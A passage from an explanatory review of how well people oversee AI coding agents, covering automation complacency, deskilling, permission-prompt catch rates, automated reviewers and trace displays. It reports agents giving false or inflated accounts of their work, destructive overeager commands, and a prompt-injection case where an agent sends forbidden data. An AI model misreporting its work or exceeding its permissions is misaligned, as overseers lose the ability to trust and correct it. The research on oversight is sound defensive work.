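| About 2:11:42 | Fell rapidly, and the stall warning stopped | The captain returned, and the co-pilots told him that they had lost control |
| 2:14:28 | Hit the sea | The crew had not identified the stall |

The co-pilots knew within seconds that the speed readings were lost, so they had the first level of situation awareness for that fault. They did not reach the second because they never understood that the aircraft was stalling. The stall warning made this harder to understand because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data. It could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the correct action seem to bring the danger back.

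The BEA also found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. This fits Bainbridge's argument closely, because automation handled the routine flying and then left two people with an unusual task they had not practised. But one accident cannot show how much of the failure came from lack of practice and how much from confusing instruments. It also does not show that these pilots had lost skill at the task, since they had never been trained for it.

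### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Endsley described an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators know less about its state and become less able to take over.

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this idea by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They considered a system more automated if it did more of a given function or took on a later function in the sequence of gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

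As automation increased, routine performance tended to improve (an average of +0.51), but performance tended to get worse when the automation broke down and people had to work by hand (−0.34). The researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average of −0.29, although four of the 11 experiments that measured it found no effect and two found an improvement.

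The trade-off was steepest when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In six experiments with this kind of automation, the averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, though not all six measured both. AI agents are well past this point, because they choose the commands and the developer only approves them. If people stay aware of a system by choosing its actions, as the researchers suggest, approving commands may not have the same effect.

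These figures show how consistently results rose or fell, not by how much. Most participants were also students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. As the degree of automation increased, situation awareness also increased, and the crews handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

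Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the experiment had not tested what happens when automation fails. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation that helped the crews follow procedures kept working. Good automation might well help people deal with a broken valve, so the result is little evidence of how they would cope if the automation itself broke down. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking which readings mattered, not what those readings currently were, so general knowledge of the plant could have raised the scores. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

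Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included no professionals in realistic settings, and that whether it applies to such work remains an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning object more fundamentally that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They argue that researchers should therefore base design principles on observations of real work instead of deducing performance from a general model.

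Part of the dispute is about what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to this question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), using three aviation incidents to challenge a narrow definition. Air France 447 shows why the term is hard to define. The autopilot disconnected because its data were bad, so in one sense it did not malfunction, but the pilots suddenly had to take over.

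Both kinds of failure occur with AI agents. If the booking site's server crashes while the agent is still working, the agent may help the developer find the fault, much as the procedure system could help the nuclear crews. If the agent caused the damage, its help is less trustworthy, and the developer's situation is closer to the one in the meta-analysis. The nuclear crews' training may also partly explain their results. Licensed operators practise handling faults in simulators as part of their job, and few people who use AI agents do anything similar.

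### Evidence of lost skill

Experiments that last an afternoon cannot show whether skills decline over months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for such a decline among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during the examination, but continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after.

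Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The estimated fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole fall. The two periods involved different patients, and the doctors' workload or other conditions may also have changed. Lower detection doesn't necessarily mean the doctors lost skill, either. They may still have known what an adenoma looked like but, having become used to an aid, searched less actively without it. If so, their performance might recover quickly, but the study was too short to show whether it would. Both lost skill and less active searching would have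 made missed adenomas more likely for patients examined in those three months.

People can also fail to gain a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those who coded by hand. The programmers were assigned to the two groups at random, so the cause is clearer than in the Polish study. However, the quiz measured what people had learned in a single session, and the assistant answered questions in a chat instead of doing the work as an agent.

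Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced connectivity in recordings of brain activity. This is weaker evidence about oversight, because reduced connectivity during a task may only mean that the person is doing less of it, and it does not measure how well they could do it alone.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

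Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent spend less time looking for evidence, comparing explanations and questioning their own conclusions. They become worse at judging the agent's work, and so less able to step in when it fails. People who start using agents before learning the job may never develop that judgement.

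The paper also describes a danger that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Companies train models on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents by measures such as how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A tired user may approve a plan because the explanation reads well. If the company treats such approvals as evidence of good work, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careless approval more likely. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend not to notice.

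Research on AI agents covers only part of the argument that relying on automation makes it hard to take over. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted a coding agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also became distant from the code they had to review, and then had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems. Some have described supervising agents as stultifying.

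These findings show that people take shortcuts when they supervise agents, but not that supervising made them worse at it. Testing for a decline would require measuring the same people before and after months of work with agents, ideally alongside a similar group working without them. The long-term decline is therefore an inference from other fields. The paper presents the training loop as a possibility and calls for more research on how cognitive abilities change where people use agents.

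Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

Some lost skills matter little. A developer who forgets the exact wording of a deployment command can look it up. Forgetting how the website depends on the database is more serious, because the developer cannot tell which repair is safe.

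### Keeping people able to take over

Bainbridge advised that a system should shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap. She wrote that if a failure develops within seconds, the process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a coding agent can usually stop. The developer may then have an hour to read the trace and understand the situation, whereas the Air France crew had only minutes. This advantage is smaller if the agent stops halfway through changing a database, or if its actions have already triggered other actions elsewhere. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents can produce failures beyond any single organisation's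 controls.

Extra time does not restore lost skill, so Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. Operators at one automated plant she knew of evidently wanted to, since they switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. Where practice on the real process is not feasible, she recommended simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of set responses.

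Mitchell and colleagues likewise propose that people regularly do the task without AI, and that organisations rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. The developer of the booking site might deploy a new version by hand once a month and occasionally practise restoring the database from a backup. This takes up some of the time the agent saves, so a manager who judges developers only by their output will discourage it.

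Other proposals aim to keep people thinking while the agent works. Users could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose whether to see its output. Either would counter the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris blamed for lost awareness. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A developer who has to write a plan before every command may soon turn the feature off.

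Organisations could also look for signs of decline, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes are higher. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. The data would then be less useful as a warning, because reviewers who know that short reviews look bad can leave a request open longer without reading it.

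## How often do people catch a dangerous action at a permission prompt?

If a developer refuses a dangerous command when it first appears, there is no damage to repair. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people refused about one dangerous command in seven.

### The experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment with an agent that asked for permission as it went. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that this decision was the point of the study. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

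Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command, a miss rate of about 86 per cent. The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way. The company's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

People refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved fastest. Still, research on vigilance and rare targets gives reason to expect a decline. The 5 per cent figure may also be closer to the rate in ordinary work, since Anthropic writes that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions at prompts every day.

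### Do people catch what the automated reviewer misses?

Anthropic published the totals, the number of commands that only the person stopped, and the number that only the reviewer stopped. The other numbers in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
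| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A person is most useful as a second check if they notice what the reviewer misses, but the testers mostly did not. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of the commands that it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 (13.6 per cent). Assuming that the 1,053 decisions were independent, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than once in a hundred such studies.

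The likely explanation is that some commands are hard for both people and models to recognise as dangerous. Anthropic does not report how many different commands the testers saw, so a few unusually deceptive ones could account for the whole pattern.

Adding the testers' judgement to the reviewer's would have cut the number of missed commands from 116 to 110. If their errors had been unrelated, it would have fallen to about 100. Even this small gain may be optimistic, because the testers decided on their own, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that people check less when they have an aid to rely on. Adding the reviewer's judgement to the testers' would have helped far more, since the reviewer blocked 800 of the 910 commands that they approved.

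These counts cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the reviewer stopped harmless commands in this experiment. An earlier version of the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary internal traffic, so indiscriminate blocking probably does not explain the reviewer's lead.

### Which way the design may bias the result

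Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the result in a post that also promotes the higher output of customers who use its automated reviewer, a week before it began making the reviewer the default on several subscription plans. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias, but the post includes neither the commands nor the data. The reviewer had an advantage if the commands came from the categories Anthropic built it to block, such as irreversible or destructive actions.

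Swapping the text may have helped the reviewer too. In March, Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" without mentioning the forced overwrite that the agent attempted. When a command is inserted into an unrelated task, the user has said little that the reviewer could mistake for consent, so the command is probably easier to block than a real overeager action.

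Some features of the design probably lowered people's score. The testers had no project of their own to lose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered this part, 82 per cent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. About 31 per cent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester who guessed that the command was harmless had little reason to refuse it, and one who wanted to finish a paid coding task had a reason to keep going.

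Other features of the test probably raised the score. The command was clearly dangerous, while a real overeager action often looks like a sensible next step. The command probably also looked out of place, and 64 per cent of the practitioners in the survey said they check unexpected requests more carefully. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more alert. One session also cannot reproduce the effect of several months in which every approval turns out to be harmless.

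Planting only one command per tester kept people from learning to expect danger, which they don't expect in real work either. But it also means we can't tell from the average whether everyone notices about one dangerous command in seven, or whether one person in seven is careful and notices nearly all of them. Choosing reviewers well could help a company if some people are much more careful than others, but not if everyone misses commands at the same rate.

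The true rate at which people catch dangerous actions would have to be more than six times what the study found to match the automated reviewer's. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the reviewer still let 11 per cent of the commands through.

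People can do much better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, allowing or denying each one. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 60 per cent of these and allowed 94 per cent of the required actions, so they weren't just refusing everything.

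Several differences could explain why these participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, had no other task, and finished in about eleven minutes. They had also just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so unwanted actions were common. How often participants blocked an action also depended heavily on what it was. Thirty of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which some of them may have wanted. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68 per cent of the unrequested actions.

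Anthropic's 13.6 per cent is therefore best read as an estimate for people who are busy with something else and receive a stream of technical requests, nearly all of them harmless. Many developers who use agents work in roughly those conditions, but the figure is not a general limit on what people can notice.

### What users do with ordinary prompts

Usage data come from real projects, where approvals have consequences, but they don't show which actions were dangerous. Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97 per cent in August. Anthropic did not explain the change. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or the mix of users and commands may have shifted.

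Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex. A mostly harmless agent would also produce a high approval rate, even with attentive users. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, users who refuse 3 per cent turn down 30 requests for every dangerous one, so they must refuse most of them for reasons other than real danger.

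Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in when an agent is working, in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 65 per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54 per cent said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer who often refuses clumsy but harmless edits would therefore look attentive in the usage data, even if they then approved a deletion without reading it.

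Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may be right, but a plan also gives them more to object to. If a plan had 16 steps and each had an independent 3 per cent chance of drawing an objection, users would object to 39 per cent of such plans even if they read each step no more closely than a prompt.

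People also have stronger views about what to build than about which command to run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70 per cent of the planning decisions in a session but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The high rejection rate shows that users don't approve everything they see, but they might still miss a dangerous step in a plan whose general approach they liked.

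If people checked more carefully when more was at stake, that would be better evidence of attention, and practitioners report that they do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may well overstate their care, so the true figures could be worse.

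Wu and colleagues found a smaller difference between types of action. They asked how often developers approved seven kinds of request without close review. Thirty-six per cent did so often or very often for access to the internet or connected services. Even for reading secrets or other sensitive files, 21 per cent did. Sixty-four per cent often did so for at least one kind of request.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer on the booking site might read every changed line and still approve the command that deletes a colleague's branches, because the deletion does not appear in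 the code under review.

#### Actions that never reach a prompt

Many users have created allow rules, which let some commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created one for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic says 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules nearly as broad, such as one that allows any Python script. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those who have written rules.

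A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off entirely, and 62 per cent of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 62 per cent figure is a poor measure of how much protection those users gave up, because it groups people who switched off every prompt with people who may have switched them off for only a narrow set of commands.

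The catch rate at permission prompts overstates the share of dangerous actions people catch overall if many of those actions never trigger a prompt. Suppose dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions and people refuse 13.6 per cent of those they see. With prompts missing from a quarter of sessions, people would stop about 10 per cent of all dangerous actions, and allow rules would lower that further. The real figure could be better if users switch prompts off mainly inside a sandbox, where mistakes matter less. But some users also switch them off when their real files are at risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

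### Do experienced users supervise better?

A user who switches off prompts may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found evidence for this by comparing Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common over a similar range. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

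Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. In its view, new users check each action in advance, while experienced users approve actions automatically and step in when something needs correcting, a kind of oversight that suits them better. The company concluded that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

Interruptions could rise without any improvement in supervision, though. Without prompts to refuse, a user has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each action partly because the product's default settings at the time required it. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, and may have differed from other users from the start.

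A rise in interruptions per turn doesn't have to mean closer supervision, because experienced users' turns may also contain more actions. Anthropic's later study of expertise found that a novice's prompt set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. If new users resemble novices and experienced users resemble experts, interrupting 5 per cent of turns works out to about one interruption per 100 actions for new users, and interrupting 9 per cent works out to about one per 133 for experienced users. This comparison is rough, because the later study rated people's knowledge of the task at hand, not how long they had used the product.

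People mostly interrupt agents for reasons other than preventing harm. Anthropic used Claude to classify half a million interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had already received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action does not appear among the common reasons, although such cases could be counted as corrections or be too rare to list.

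Wu and colleagues found no evidence that experienced users compensate for giving agents more freedom by looking more closely at the requests they still receive or by adding other safeguards. They compared the freedom that developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often those developers approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more freedom went with more such approvals. Freedom was not significantly associated with the use of any safeguard. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot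 show that either freedom or knowledge made anyone less careful.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same 400 people over time, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before it joins the project. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most tended to comment less.

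Approvals of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. The agents received updates during the period, so reviewers may have had good reason to trust them more, and may have commented less because there was less to criticise. The researchers could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. The study also concerns finished code, which reviewers can reject before it takes effect, whereas a person watching an agent run commands may be too late to stop a harmful one.

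Expertise helps when an agent gets into difficulty. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions with errors, failed tests or similar problems, those led by experts ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Someone who understands the task can tell the agent what it got wrong. This supports the more modest part of Anthropic's interpretation, that some experienced users can steer an agent well without approving every step. But neither of Anthropic's usage studies measured whether those users notice a dangerous action in time to stop it, and the other evidence gives little reason to assume they do.

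### What browser warnings achieved

Research on web browsers had already shown that people do not ignore every security message. *Alice in Warningland*, a field study of Firefox and Chrome, recorded more than 25 million warnings during ordinary browsing in 2013. Users continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, although earlier research and popular opinion held that such warnings were largely useless.

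Users paid less attention to warnings that a browser could not confirm a website's identity, continuing past a third of them in Firefox and 70 per cent in Chrome. These warnings often have innocent causes, such as an expired certificate, so continuing was not always a mistake. The large gap between the browsers suggests that design and circumstances affect whether people continue, although the researchers could not attribute it to any single cause.

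A browser shows a malware warning because it has found a reason to suspect the page, so the user has to decide whether to believe the warning. A permission prompt usually appears because no allow rule covers the action, whether that action is running a test or erasing a database. The user has to work out whether it is dangerous.

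## Can reviewers judge an action from what they are shown?

The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment saw clearly dangerous commands. But many harmful requests look harmless even to someone who reads every word, because the prompt leaves out the facts needed to judge them.

### What a command leaves out

Of the 290 reports of file damage and leaks in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved approval prompts that gave the user too little information. Some prompts showed a long chain of commands on one line, which few people could interpret. Others were short and familiar. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show. A command that builds a program can also run code from a stranger's package. In the paper's example, a malicious package reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in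 to other machines, while the user sees only an ordinary request to build the project.

These reports can't show how often prompts are uninformative, because people mostly write such reports after something has gone wrong. But they do show that careful reading has limits. The developer could read a short script before approving it, but not the code of several hundred packages.

The researchers therefore suggest letting the command run and reviewing its effects afterwards. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area and applies them to the real files only if the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of files the agent added, modified, renamed or deleted. Agents that could see the effects of their commands undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area, where a user could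 still reject them, though a tired user might miss them in the list.

Staging can't undo an agent's reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Staging also can't hold back changes on other machines. In the booking site session, the agent logged in to a web server and tried to delete branches in a shared repository, and staging on the developer's own computer would not have prevented either.

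In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an automated reviewer receives a similar report of effects, along with the command and the user's task. Its instructions tell it to look for code that the command sets up to run later, such as at the next startup, and not to treat a lack of visible network activity as proof that the command is safe. A person reading a list of effects needs the same caution.

### When the harm lies in earlier steps

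An approval prompt can describe an action accurately but leave out what makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and then send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing a prompt injection, copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, and asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

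To catch the problem here, the user has to connect the attachment with a step the agent took several actions earlier. Checking the recipient's address would catch a file being sent to a stranger, but it wouldn't catch this.

The researchers designed a display that makes this connection for the user. Its software records each tool call and tracks which files each new file was made from, without relying on the agent's description of its work. If the agent reads the raw rows and then writes a new file, the software assumes the new file may contain them. The user sees their original instruction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The display doesn't indicate whether this breaks the instruction.

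To test this, the researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four displays. Each person judged 12 requests, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
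| The original instruction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first display and the full log, and by another 8.3 when the researchers organised the same facts around the action's consequence. After statistical adjustment, the second drop was 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Organising the facts may therefore have made no difference to safety, although it saved people about five seconds per decision.

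The extra information takes longer to review. At a hundred prompts a day, the times in the table add up to 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the last display. People also found the fuller displays more demanding. Even with the best display, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe and they had no other work to do. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

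The organised display also gave no advantage over the log when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, though 30 decisions are too few to be sure.

The display also depends on the accuracy of the software behind it. In a separate test, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 legitimate actions. With an incomplete record of events, it caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete. A confident but wrong statement could cause the automation bias that the display is meant to reduce, so the researchers link every statement to its evidence and mark where evidence is missing. They have yet to test whether people would catch a wrong statement.

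The software was also effective with no person involved. When it blocked actions automatically, one agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

### Approving one action and running another

Even a well-informed approval is useless if the agent then does something else. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that an action, or the conditions around it, may change between approval and execution. For example, the developer might read a clean-up script and approve the command that runs it, but the agent edits the script before running the command. The command is the same, but it now does something the developer never saw. Or the developer might approve the deletion of an abandoned branch, and a colleague adds new work to it just before the agent deletes it.

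The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact action. The software stores the tool, file and recipient that the user saw, compares them with the request just before running it, and asks for approval again if anything has changed. For a script, it also needs to store a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the script's contents that changes if anyone edits them. For the branch, it needs to record the latest version at the time the developer approved. Approvals should also expire. Otherwise, an approval given on Monday could authorise the same command on Friday, when it may do something different.

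Strict binding leads to more prompts, because even harmless changes cancel an approval. It also conflicts with allow rules, which exist to approve actions that nobody has seen yet.

### Finding errors in a long trace

If single prompts leave out earlier steps, an alternative is to show people the whole trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors this way. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company, who used or reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

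In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary trace, a list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of the six users noticed. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

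The second study tested three shorter formats on finished tasks. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The formats were used with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. This mistake is easy to make with a flowchart because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when one step contains an error that isn't shown, such as a price taken from the wrong page.

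In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary trace. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the linked checklist, down from 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, or two more correct judgements out of 48. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the linked checklist, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. All these estimates are imprecise because the study had so few participants. Many also redid the tasks in a browser, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy.

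The higher confidence may have come partly from the checklist's green ticks. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

Many users don't read the trace and rely on the message an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the recorded actions in thousands of real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a final message with four claims. On average, the message referred to about one action in eleven.

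The reports' errors are more worrying than their omissions, since any useful summary leaves out most steps. One included the false claim that all tests had passed, when the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. The further the agent departed from its original plan, the more closely the report tended to resemble that plan. This finding rests on a coarse comparison of the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing. If it holds, the summary is least informative when the agent has improvised, which is when the user most needs to know what it did.

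Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent). In a separate set of cases, where users had challenged a claim and the agent had backed down, 69 per cent of the classified claims overstated success. Sorting out such a case took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

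Agents also overstate how thoroughly they have checked other work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files and say how much they had covered. Each set was small enough for the model to handle at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, and even by this generous standard, agents left files unread in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agent either claimed full coverage in its final report or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

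An admission of failure seems more reliable than a claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record. A user with limited time can therefore reasonably believe agents that report a problem and spend that time checking those that report none.

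After an accident, the agent's own account often doesn't help reviewers either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined reports of such accidents. Among the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm it had caused, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68 per cent and gave a false account in another 11 per cent.

### Checking without finding the fault

Better records would not fully solve the problem, because people can have all the information they need and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers explained in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code,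 run it with their own examples and question the agent.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

The researchers distinguish three meanings of "oversight". Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

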